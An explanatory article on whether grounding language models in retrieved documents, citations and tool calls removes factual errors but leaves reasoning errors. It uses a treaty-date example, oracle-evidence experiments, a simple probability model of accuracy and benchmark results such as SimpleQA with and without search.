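# Whether Grounding Language Models in Sources and Tools Fixes Factual Errors but Not Reasoning Errors

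## How language models are connected to sources and tools

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to set its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Grounding means tying the model's output to something outside those weights, whether documents that a search returns, sources that the text cites, or the results of other programs. A common view is that grounding fixes a model's factual errors but not its reasoning errors.

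### Text from the weights alone

Formally, a language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write it as a product in which each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To answer a question, it starts with the question as the sequence, computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. The model doesn't look anything up during this process. What it can state this way is called its parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights).

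CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, entered into force before the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A question about which came into force first is easy to get wrong because the Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and CITES only in March 1973. But a treaty binds no state until enough states have ratified it. CITES needed ten ratifications and entered into force on 1 July 1975, while the Vienna Convention needed thirty-five and entered into force on 27 January 1980.

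A plain model may well answer correctly, because both treaties are famous and their dates appear in many texts. It may also write "the Vienna Convention, which entered into force in 1969", which is grammatical and plausible but gives the wrong year. A wrong answer can come from a recall error, in which the model lacks a correct date, or from an inference error, in which it produces both dates correctly but still names the wrong treaty.

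Language models can write fluently and still state falsehoods because their training text supports fluency better than factual accuracy. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in every document, while a person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only in one obituary. Kalai and colleagues formalize this contrast in a theorem about pretraining, the stage in which the model learns next-word prediction. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect distinguish valid statements from invalid ones, so the researchers compare generation with the yes-or-no task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that the rate of generated errors is at least roughly twice the error rate on the yes-or-no task.

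For arbitrary facts, the analysis gives a more concrete lower bound on errors. The share of false answers is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating unseen events. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text will still complete "was born on" with a date, even when the right one was missing from that text. By this argument, the model should be fairly reliable about a treaty its training text mentions often, but not about a fisheries protocol that one government gazette printed once.

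The floor on errors holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods. It applies to the model immediately after pretraining, and later stages of training can correct such errors. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual benchmarks discourage this correction, since most of them score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Researchers call the resulting confident falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, reports that three popular chat models, none of which searched the web, gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all of them wrong.

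### Retrieval-augmented generation

If a model gets a fact wrong because the fact is stored too weakly in its weights, an obvious remedy is to give the model the fact when it answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does this. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method and its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure as a short algorithm with two halves, one run in advance and the other for every question.

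The system splits its documents in advance into chunks short enough to paste into a prompt. Lewis and colleagues split all of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. In a step called embedding, a second neural network, the encoder, then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as the chunk's position in an abstract space. Chunks on similar topics end up close together even when they share few words. The system stores all the vectors in an index.

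When a question arrives, an encoder embeds it too, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. Lewis and colleagues measure nearness by the dot product of the two vectors and turn the scores into probabilities:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

x is the question, z is a chunk, and q(x) and d(z) are their vectors. An older method, BM25, matches keywords instead, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. Many systems combine the two methods. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which BM25 first gathers a hundred or more candidates and embeddings then narrow them to a handful. A reranking step can sort the remaining passages by relevance and drop the weakest.

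The survivors go into the model's context, the stretch of text that it conditions on, together with the question. Then the model generates an answer by the same next-token loop as before. In the original design the system weighs the answers that different passages would lead to:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the top passages, so an answer y scores well if passages that fit the question make it probable. Lewis and colleagues also built a variant in which each token of the answer can draw on a different passage. Most later systems use a simpler method, pasting all the passages into the model's input one after another, which works with any existing model.

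For the treaty question, a good search returns one passage with the date in January 1980 and another with the date in July 1975, so the model doesn't have to recall either from its weights. An operator can also correct or update the facts by replacing documents in the index, without retraining the model. A bad search might return three passages about the Vienna Convention and none about CITES, or a passage on CITES that mentions only the signing in 1973. This is a retrieval error, and the model then has to rely on its weights or report that the information is missing. To make this error less likely, some systems first split the question into two, one for each treaty.

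Even after a perfect search, the model in a RAG system still has to infer that 1975 comes before 1980 and that the signing dates are irrelevant. It does this with the same weights and procedure as it would without retrieval, because retrieval changes only the text that the model conditions on. This is the main intuition behind the common view that grounding fixes factual errors but not reasoning errors.

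### Citation

A reader who sees only the finished answer cannot tell whether "1 July 1975" came from a passage or from the model's weights. Citations are supposed to show where it came from, and systems produce them in two ways.

Some models cite sources as they write. The system labels each retrieved passage, for instance with a number, and the model learns through instructions or training to put a passage's label after each statement that draws on it. The model predicts the label as it does any other token, so the label can point to a real page that does not contain the claim (a support error), for much the same reason that a predicted date can be wrong.

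Other systems add citations after the text is written. A second process extracts the individual claims, searches for a source for each and attaches what it finds. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of RARR, which inserts citations into existing text while preserving its style. A source found after a claim was written cannot have informed it, but the system can still detect a false claim by comparing it with the source, and then revise it.

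With either method, the answer about the treaties would cite one source for the 1980 date and another for the 1975 date. The conclusion the user asked for, that CITES came first, may have no source of its own, because there may be no document that compares the two treaties. A reader who wants to check it has to repeat the inference from the two cited dates.

### Tool calls and search agents

Tools can take over some of that inference. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a calculator, a code interpreter, a database or a search engine. The developer describes the available tools in the model's context. To use one, the model generates a call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Software around the model recognizes the call, pauses generation, runs the program and adds the result to the context. The model then continues generating text,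 conditioned on the result as well as the earlier context.

For the treaties, the call could be a line of code that checks whether 1 July 1975 is earlier than 27 January 1980. The interpreter will return "true" every time. The model's weights no longer do the comparison, as they would with retrieval alone. The model still has to choose the tool, copy the right dates into the call and interpret "true". *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that hand over more of the work. In one of them, Logic-LM, the language model only translates a problem into symbols, and a separate reasoning program does the deduction. A mistake in the translation then passes into the deduction unnoticed.

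A search agent is a model that runs the tool loop many times, with search as its main tool. Li and colleagues name two early patterns, ReAct and IRCoT. In ReAct, the model alternates between writing a line of reasoning, taking an action such as a search, and reading the result. IRCoT inserts searches between the steps of a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, so that each step can shape the next query. An ordinary RAG system searches once, with the user's question, before the model starts reasoning.

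To answer the treaty question, an agent might first write that it needs two entry-into-force dates. It searches for the Vienna Convention and finds a page that gives both 1969 and 1980; 1980 is the date it needs. It then searches for CITES and finds a page that gives only the 1973 signing date. A single-pass system would have to answer from that page, but the agent writes that the date is still missing, searches again with the words "entry into force", and finds July 1975. It compares the dates itself or with a line of code, then writes a cited answer. Deep research agents, which OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer, repeat this cycle over many searches and produce a cited report.

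In such a loop, the model's reasoning determines which facts it retrieves. If the model treats "signed" and "in force" as the same thing, it may stop after the page that gives the date 1973 and report that the Vienna Convention came first, with two genuine citations. One more query would have found the missing date. Someone who saw only the answer could classify this as a factual error because a needed date is absent, although the cause was a confusion of concepts. Retrieved text can also improve the reasoning, as when a search result containing the phrase "entered into force on" alerts the model to the distinction.

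### The view under test

The common view has two parts. The first is that grounding removes factual errors. The second is that grounding does not reduce reasoning errors.

Lewis and colleagues designed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for what they called knowledge-intensive tasks, which a person could not reasonably do without an outside source. They criticized the memory of models that store knowledge only in their parameters, because such models cannot easily expand or revise what they have stored, offer little insight into where a prediction comes from, and hallucinate. Five years later, *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025), which covered 128 highly cited studies, still described RAG as a way to address invented facts, stale knowledge and specialized questions. Reasoning was left to a separate line of research, which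 produced chain-of-thought.

Li and colleagues write in their survey *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* that RAG "lifts the factuality" of language models but "falls short on problems that demand multistep inference". Wang and colleagues likewise find that RAG excels at fact-oriented questions but often struggles with mathematics and with multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining separate facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. A model that receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K has a poor representation for counting letters, and they note that search may not help with this kind of miscalculation.

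These statements are weaker than the conclusion people draw from them, that grounding fixes factual errors but not reasoning errors. A method can improve factuality without eliminating factual errors, and it can help with multi-step problems even if it falls short on them. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* treats the two weaknesses as intertwined, since missing knowledge can impede reasoning and flawed reasoning can lead a model to misuse knowledge. On this view, retrieval can help a model reason by supplying a missing premise.

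The claim that grounding fixes factual errors but not reasoning errors also depends on whether grounding includes the results of tools. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* uses the same two categories, pairing "knowledge-based" hallucinations with RAG and "logic-based" ones with reasoning methods. But Li and colleagues count calculators and code interpreters as reasoning methods, along with search engines when the model calls them in the middle of a problem. If grounding includes tool results, their classification contradicts the claim that it doesn't fix reasoning errors. If grounding means retrieved text alone, the claim is only that a model with the right documents draws inferences no better than it did without them.

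## What counts as a factual error and what counts as a reasoning error

To test whether grounding leaves reasoning unchanged, researchers have to sort errors by cause, which is hard to do from the final answer alone. The same false sentence about CITES and the Vienna Convention can come from a missing date, a bad search or a faulty comparison.

### Four kinds of error

A recall error is a false or missing premise. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, and a model that names another band has made a recall error. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it when asked. To find out which, the paper tests whether the model can supply the fact when shown the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. By this measure,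 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them without first writing out some reasoning.

A retrieval error occurs when the search fails to return the passage the model needs. In *ChemExplain*, Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran into many of these errors while building exam questions from chemistry papers. For each molecule drawn in a figure, their system had to find the text about it. Papers often describe families of compounds that differ by a single group of atoms, and when the system searched without the compound's label (such as "4b"), half of the text it returned was about a different compound.

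*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of a support error, in which a genuine source does not support the model's claim. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited the SimpleQA paper, which requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A support error can also occur when the claim is true, for instance if a model correctly states that CITES took effect on 1 July 1975 but cites a page that mentions only the signing in 1973. The term describes a mismatch between a claim and its source, whatever the cause, which may be poor recall, a poor search or a careless reading.

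An inference error is a wrong step from premises that were correct and available, such as naming the wrong treaty despite having both dates. Identifying one requires agreement about what follows from the premises. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark for language models' memory systems, includes a stored note that Marek gives his carved coin only to friends of at least seven years. A friend of eight years asks whether Marek will give him the coin, and the model answers "Probably — but not guaranteed." The benchmark counts this as a reasoning failure because the expected answer is yes. But "only" makes seven years of friendship a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so the model's answer is arguably the better inference.

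### The oracle-evidence test

Oracle evidence is correct and sufficient evidence for answering a question, which the experimenter puts in the model's context to rule out memory and search as causes of an error. If the error disappears, the model had lacked a premise. An error that remains is an inference error, because the model had the evidence it needed. When a system fails with its own search results but succeeds with oracle evidence, the search results caused the failure.

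Chen and colleagues ran this test on their chemistry questions. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, names an observed effect, such as resistance to oxidation, and offers four explanations that attribute the effect to different parts of the structure, all of which appear in the drawing. GPT-5.4 got 140 of 600 questions wrong, and a chemist sorted these errors by reading the model's written reasoning. In 10 cases the model had misread the drawing, and in 30 it lacked the relevant chemistry. In the other 100 it had the structure and the chemistry right but attributed the effect to the wrong part, which the researchers call an attribution error.

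They then asked the questions again, adding a description of the structure, a statement of the chemistry behind each option, or both. As a control, they reran the original prompt. The table gives the share of GPT-5.4's wrong answers that became right.

| Original error | Rerun only | With structure | With chemistry | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread drawing (10) | 20% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
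| Missing chemistry (30) | 17% | 23% | 70% | 77% |
| Wrong attribution (100) | 14% | 17% | 16% | 19% |

The rerun matters because a model's output varies between attempts, so some wrong answers are corrected by chance. Compared with the rerun, supplying the chemistry repaired most of the knowledge gaps, but nothing the researchers added had a significant effect on the attribution errors. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much weaker open model, showed the same pattern. Of the 100 attribution errors, 90 were on questions that at least five of eight chemists had answered correctly without seeing the source paper, so the errors weren't simply due to bad questions. The common view therefore holds up well in this experiment, since supplying knowledge filled gaps in knowledge but did little to improve the inference that followed.

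The result depends on how the experimenter writes the evidence. Chen and colleagues banned words such as "stronger" and "dominant" from the structural descriptions, because a hint about which feature mattered most would have given the model the inference along with the premises. Evidence can also be too raw, as in *ListQA* (2026), which asks questions whose answers are lists and supplies the whole Wikipedia page. Every model gained far more from the page than from extra reasoning, but errors remained, and small models in particular had trouble combining the rows and columns of a supplied table.

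*DocScope* (2026) refines the test for long documents by supplying the relevant pages, then the relevant regions of those pages, then the individual facts. Supplying the facts brought the largest gain in accuracy for all four models, while marking the regions added little to supplying the pages. A model that fails with the right page but succeeds with the fact extracted from it had trouble reading the page. Whether it made an inference error or lacked a premise depends on whether the page or the fact counts as the evidence.

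Evidence can also replace one error with another. *METER* (2026), a benchmark on causal reasoning about a text, found that explicit evidence raised accuracy and reduced unfounded claims in most models, but that more answers reversed cause and effect. An experimenter who records only whether each answer is right or wrong would miss such a replacement and conclude that the original error had survived.

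### Five hard cases

Many of the errors that are hard to classify come from mathematics. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, examined 583 competition-style problems that Llama-3.3-70B had answered wrongly. They sorted the mistakes by hand into 21 classes and assigned 634 labels, because some solutions contained more than one kind of mistake.

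**A forgotten theorem.** A theorem can be looked up, so a proof that fails because one is missing contains a recall error. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supplying theorems helps, using 34 research-level proofs. Each had to show that a route-planning algorithm's result is never worse than the best possible route by more than a certain factor. Without help, four leading models succeeded on 9–26% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the lemmas (auxiliary theorems) from the published proofs, every model improved, and success rates rose to 29–44%. Most attempts still failed, often because a model applied a lemma without checking that its conditions held.

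The same experiment shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of error by inspection. The graders classified 272 errors as logical without the lemmas and 230 with them, so some apparent gaps in logic may have been missing theorems. But when the prompt also contained a generic template for step-by-step reasoning, adding the lemmas increased the number of logical errors from 239 to 255. The counts don't show whether the lemmas made the remaining steps more reliable.

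**The wrong algorithm.** Suppose a model has to find the fewest coins that make 6, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. It takes the largest coin first and answers 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses one coin fewer. The model may lack the method that compares all the combinations, or it may be able to describe that method but have failed to choose it. The simplest form of oracle evidence can't separate these two causes, because naming the right algorithm both supplies the knowledge and makes the choice. A fairer test would describe several algorithms, say when each one works, and leave the choice to the model. If the model still took the largest coin first, the error would be one of inference.

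Misreading a question is an inference error under these definitions, because the correct premise was already in the prompt. Llama ignored a condition in the problem in 53 cases, introduced one that wasn't there in 31, and misinterpreted one in 27. The oracle test can instead classify a misreading as a missing premise. GPT-5.4 corrected its errors on 8 of the 10 drawings it had misread when it was given a verbal description of the structure, although the description contained nothing that wasn't in the drawing. Success with oracle evidence therefore points to a missing premise only if the evidence adds information that wasn't already in the model's context.

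Researchers differ on how to classify an arithmetic slip, such as writing 7 × 8 = 54 in an otherwise correct solution. Fan and colleagues would call this faulty reasoning; their example is 1 + 1 = 3. The annotation scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts mathematical errors and wrong formulas as factual errors. Some evidence from inside a model supports classifying the slip as factual. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a language model's weights to remove the components most active when it recites memorized text. The edit damaged arithmetic and factual recall but spared logical reasoning and the ability to find a fact in a supplied passage. Arithmetic in that model seems to rely on narrow, specialized structures, much as recall does.

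The test must limit oracle evidence to the premises of a problem and exclude the results of working it out. Otherwise, an experimenter could make any inference error disappear by supplying the result of the step that failed, such as 7 × 8 = 56. Under this rule, an arithmetic slip is an inference error, regardless of how the model's weights store multiplication.

A model can give a true fact that answers the wrong question. Asked when the Vienna Convention entered into force, for example, it might answer 1969, the year the convention opened for signature. A source might well support that date. The oracle test works well here. If the model switches to 1980 once the correct date is in its context, it had answered 1969 because it lacked the right date. If it still answers 1969 with both dates in the context, it has confused signature with entry into force. The attribution errors in chemistry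 are similar, because the model credited a part of the molecule that was present but not mainly responsible for the effect. Of those 100 errors, 81 remained when the model was given all the evidence.

### When a method counts as knowledge

Errors are hardest to classify when a model has a rule but not the conditions for using it. *MedEvo* (2026), which classifies errors in medical diagnosis, has a category under knowledge gaps for general rules whose prerequisites or exceptions are missing. Yoshida and colleagues treat it as a logical error when a model uses a theorem whose prerequisites do not hold. This is their most common class, with 77 cases.

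Their totals depend heavily on that decision. They count only 32 errors of mathematical knowledge, about 5% of the labels. Counting the 77 misapplied theorems as knowledge errors too would raise the figure to 109, or 17%. Either placement is defensible, because a student who uses a theorem where it doesn't apply may never have learned its limits, or may have learned them and not checked. *MedEvo* accepts a knowledge-gap label only where there is evidence that the rule was missing. That requirement is sound, but a written solution often doesn't provide such evidence.

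Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, classify errors differently. Their scheme, adapted from research on students' errors, treats a missing formula as a knowledge gap and puts choosing a wrong procedure in its own class, separate from misconceptions. In early trials, when they had language models produce errors of a given class, the models often produced errors of a neighboring class instead, especially between misconceptions and wrong procedures. People can separate classes more reliably when the criteria are narrow. Three chemists who reclassified 850 errors for Chen and colleagues agreed on 96.5% of them.

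Other definitions settle the question about grounding before any experiment is run. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, counts departures from factual correctness as reasoning failures. Under that definition, a document that corrects a fact also repairs a reasoning failure, so the common view that grounding doesn't fix reasoning errors is false by definition. If arithmetic slips count as factual errors, as in the scheme that includes wrong formulas, a model can make many factual errors even with every relevant document in its context.

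Part of the dispute is therefore about classification. A consistent rule is to treat the statement of a method, including its conditions, as a premise, and to treat choosing the method and carrying it out as inference. This fits what systems can retrieve. *RAG+* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes inference rules and problem-solving strategies in the collection its system searches, and the *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) counts theorems among the knowledge it supplies. Under this rule, when retrieving a theorem corrects a failed proof, it has fixed a recall error. Someone who calls every failed proof a reasoning error would agree about what happened to the proof but would say that grounding repaired the reasoning.

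### A ranking of tasks

Tasks also differ in how much work remains once the model has the evidence. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to distinguish knowledge from reasoning. Retrieving knowledge involves little or no transformation of the information, while reasoning involves intermediate operations such as calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. Most tasks need some of both, so the paper treats the two as ends of a continuum.

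Four levels along it are useful for judging what grounding can do:

- Recall asks for a fact that some document states, such as the date on which CITES entered into force.
- Inference asks for something that follows from stated facts, such as which of the two treaties came first.
- Synthesis asks for an account built from many sources that may overlap or conflict, such as a history of why the Vienna Convention took more than a decade to enter into force.
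- Judgment asks for a decision that the sources inform but do not settle. A court that has to interpret CITES might ask how much weight to give the Vienna Convention's rules, which entered into force after states had concluded CITES.

The best-known ranking of this type is Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to classify what a task demands of a learner. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies the six levels of the revised version to language models: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. Understanding includes inferring and comparing, applying means carrying out a procedure, and analyzing means working out how parts relate to a whole. Evaluating comes below creating because people often must evaluate before they can create. In the four-level ranking, by contrast, judgment comes last because documents do the least to settle the answer at that level.

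Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) and Beyond*, rank questions by what a model has to get from external data. For any question q they define Dep(q), the smallest set of passages that an answer requires. Their four levels are as follows:

- An explicit fact stands in the data as it is, such as the host city of the 2024 Summer Olympics.
- An implicit fact takes a simple deduction, often across passages. To name the majority party in the country where Canberra is located, a model has to combine the fact that Canberra is in Australia with a fact about Australian politics.
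- An interpretable rationale is a written procedure that the model has to follow, such as regulatory guidance for assessing a drug application or a manual for managing chest pain.
- A hidden rationale is a way of reasoning that nobody has written down, and that the model has to infer from examples. An operations team's records of past computer failures may show which fixes worked without explaining why anyone tried them.

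| Task | Nearest levels in Bloom's taxonomy | Nearest query levels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Remember | Explicit facts |
| Inference | Understand, apply | Implicit facts, interpretable rationales |
| Synthesis | Analyze, create | No level of its own |
| Judgment | Evaluate | Interpretable and hidden rationales |

The correspondence is loose, because Zhao and colleagues have no separate level for synthesis and place multi-hop questions under implicit facts. Their third level bears most on the common view. If a document can contain the procedure for a decision, grounding can supply part of the reasoning, and the model only has to follow the procedure correctly.

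None of these rankings predicts where models will fail, because they order tasks by what they demand, and a demanding task can be easy for a particular model. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), 25 models averaged 90% on questions that required remembering, 55% on understanding, 76% on applying, 82% on analyzing, and 38% on evaluating. *STEMVerse* (2026) found that scores in science and mathematics generally fell toward the higher levels, though its models did best at understanding. Stronger models may show no decline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were often nearly perfect at all four levels it tested, from applying to creating.

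### A simple model of accuracy

A small probability model shows how errors of fact and errors of inference combine. Suppose that a question requires n facts, each of which is available to the model with probability r, and m steps of inference, each correct with probability i. If the model needs all of them, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

P(correct) = rⁿ × iᵐ

Suppose a question requires three facts and four inference steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. Without documents, the probability r that it has each fact is 0.70, so its accuracy is 0.70³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.28. Good retrieval raises r to 0.97, and accuracy rises to 0.97³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.74. Accuracy more than doubles, although the model is no better at any inference step.

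So a higher score on a reasoning benchmark does not show that reasoning improved. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* makes the same point about benchmarks in general, noting that science questions often require a model to recall a fact before applying it, and that one can't tell from the total score which step the model got right. In the example, a model with worse access to facts (r = 0.95) and better inference (i = 0.965) would also have an accuracy of 0.74.

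Oracle evidence helps separate the two quantities because it sets r to 1. Accuracy with oracle evidence therefore estimates iᵐ, which here is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Better retrieval can't raise accuracy above this limit, because the most it can do is supply every fact. The limit falls as tasks get longer, and would be about 0.36 with twenty steps instead of four.

Retrieved documents may also lower i, which the calculation so far has held constant. A search returns some passages that are on topic but useless, and the model has to reason through a longer and more cluttered text. Suppose a model already knows its subject, with r = 0.95 and i = 0.95. Its accuracy without documents is about 0.70. If retrieval raises r to 0.97 as before but lowers i to 0.90, accuracy falls to 0.97³ × 0.90⁴, or about 0.60, even though each fact is more likely to be available.

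In general, if documents change r₀ to r₁ and i₀ to i₁, they help only when

(r₁ / r₀)ⁿ > (i₀ / i₁)ᵐ

For the well-informed model, a fall in i from 0.95 to about 0.935 would cancel the benefit. The model that began with r = 0.70 has much more to gain, so it would still benefit unless i fell below about 0.74. The same search system could therefore help a model that lacks the facts and harm one that has most of them, even if both handle documents the same way.

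### What the independence assumption hides

The formula assumes that a missing fact always makes the answer wrong. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) compared the evidence that models identified in a book with the answers they gave. Both were right in 18.8% of cases, only the evidence was right in 19.7%, and only the answer was right in 14.2%, usually because the model drew on its parametric knowledge or on a passage it had wrongly connected to the question. These figures imply that models answered correctly about 49% of the time with the right evidence and about 23% of the time with the wrong evidence. Evidence made a large difference, but under the formula the second figure would be zero.

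It also treats all facts as equally likely to be available. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them far less often, with a gap that frequently exceeded 25 percentage points. Obscure facts tend to be needed in the same question. A question about a minor fisheries protocol, for example, is likely to need three facts that are all hard to recall. Suppose that r averages 0.70, but is 0.95 for half of the questions and 0.45 for the other half. Accuracy without documents is then about 0.39 instead of 0.28, because the model usually recalls all three facts for the easy questions. If retrieval raises r to 0.97 everywhere, the gain is 36 points, while a calculation from the average alone would give 46 and exaggerate the benefit of grounding.

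Steps of inference also depend on one another. In the route-planning proofs, an early mistake tended to carry through all the later steps, and proofs with earlier first errors scored lower overall. When lemmas were supplied, the first error came on average about 30% of the way through the proof instead of 24%. Dependence can also help, because a model that detects a contradiction may go back and correct the step that caused it, whereas the formula assumes that mistakes are never corrected.

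The common view depends most on the assumption that r and i are separate, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. The chemistry experiment nearly fits this assumption, because supplying knowledge had almost no effect on attribution errors. But Calderon and colleagues found that writing out intermediate reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not state directly, so better reasoning can raise r without any documents. In a search agent, r and i are even more closely connected, because the agent's inferences determine its queries.

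## Looking up single facts

Answering a question about one documented fact requires almost no inference. In the formula above, accuracy on such questions depends mainly on r, the probability that the fact is available. Search should raise r a great deal, so grounding should be most likely to remove factual errors on these questions.

### SimpleQA with and without search

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The writer of each question had to link to a web page that supported the answer, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. Writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong.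 A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

These rules favor search because they select questions that a model answers badly from memory but that some web page answers. Wikipedia is among the sources for about four in five of the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the company's 2025 model, answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly without web access. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% for the same model with web search, though they give no source for the figure. They also report 90% for a search version of GPT-4o. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o without search, it scored 38%.

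Errors in the questions or answer key limit how high a system can score. To estimate how common they are, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person, whose answers disagreed with the key in 56 cases. In half of these, the third person or the grading model had made a mistake. The other 28 came from a fault in the question or the key, an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources disagreed, as History.com and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A perfect system would therefore score around 97%, and these faults could account for more than half of the 4.9% that GPT-5-thinking missed.

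Accuracy also treats a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance alike. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and −p for a wrong answer:

score = (share correct) − p × (share incorrect)

Search improves GPT-5-thinking's score more when the penalty for a wrong answer, p, is larger. With p = 1, the model scores 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 per question without search. With search, it scores at least 0.951 − 0.049, or about 0.90, counting all its remaining answers as wrong. With p = 9, a model must get nine in ten attempted questions right to break even, and search raises GPT-5-thinking's score from −3.05 to at least 0.51.

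### Newer models and newer facts

Every SimpleQA question was answerable by the end of 2023, so a current model's training text may contain the answers or the benchmark itself. Several researchers have avoided this problem by asking about facts that emerged after training.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 facts that changed after mid-February 2026, such as a footballer's club or a warning on a drug label. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks with questions about BBC reports published the same day, each with five possible answers. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) describes a smaller test of 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025, with "not enough information" as an option.

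| Test | System | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 95.1% |
| Changed facts (Walters and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| Same-day news (Suzgun and colleagues) | Several chatbots | 51–61% | 89–97% |
| November 2025 news (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
| November 2025 news (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |

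The rows aren't strictly comparable. Walters and colleagues leave out questions that the model declined to answer, while the two news tests count them as wrong or offer answer options that a model can eliminate. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best chatbots and by an average of 16–17% across all six. Still, the gains are large in every row. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

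Search adds much less on some other tests. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which covers many academic disciplines, gave five frontier models unlimited web search, and their scores rose by only 1.5 to 5.2 points. We can't tell from the gains alone whether the models already knew most of what they needed or the questions required more than looking something up.

Models also answer more questions correctly without search than they used to. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy without search rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a harder test with no tools, tells models to answer only if they are confident, then subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8. GPT-5 was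 among the most accurate models, with 39% correct, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the other questions.

A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, on a revised set that excludes questions that had become too easy. The difference between the two figures implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. So the best models still make many recall errors on specialist questions, but search has far fewer to correct than in 2025.

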